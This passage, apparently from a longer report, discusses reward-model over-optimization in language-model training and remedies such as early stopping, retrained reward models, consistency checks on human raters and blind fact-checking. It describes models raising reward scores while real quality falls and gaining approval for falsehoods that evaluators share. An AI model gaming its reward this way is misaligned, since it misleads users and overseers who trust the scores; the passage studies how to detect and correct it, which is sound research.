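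Simulated partisans can still be more accurate than people's guesses about their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products, while a simulated Republican reflected that support much more accurately. The result covers only six survey questions. Developers could use simulated raters to find weak drafts early but would still need real people to set the reward.

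### Early stopping and fresh ratings

The simplest remedy for over-optimization is to stop training before quality falls. The reward model's scores keep rising even after that point, so they can't be used to detect it. In some experiments, Ye and Benton checked about 100 new outputs with the expert after every 50 training steps. The point where quality began to fall varied from run to run, so a fixed stopping time would not have been reliable.

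They also tried retraining the reward model after each stretch of training, using the expert's judgments of the model's latest writing. This achieved about 80% to 100% of the improvement available from training on the expert directly, with 3 to 20 times fewer expert judgments. The expert's written comments mattered a great deal. When the reward model learned only from numerical scores, over-optimization returned within 200 steps of every update. This suggests that RLCF would benefit from asking raters to explain their ratings.

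Human ratings can be harder to use than those of an AI expert. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer rating questions without having a settled opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority judgment of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Asking some people to rate the same text twice would help developers identify unreliable answers, but it would leave raters less time for new texts.

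New ratings can correct a reward model that wrongly predicts approval, but they would not reveal that Z is false, because 90% of each group does approve of it. Wang and colleagues warn that repeated updates can leave a model and its evaluators with the same blind spots. To find falsehoods like Z, developers would need fact-checkers to examine a sample of the model's highest-scoring texts at each update. The fact-checkers would have access to the evidence but would not see the scores.
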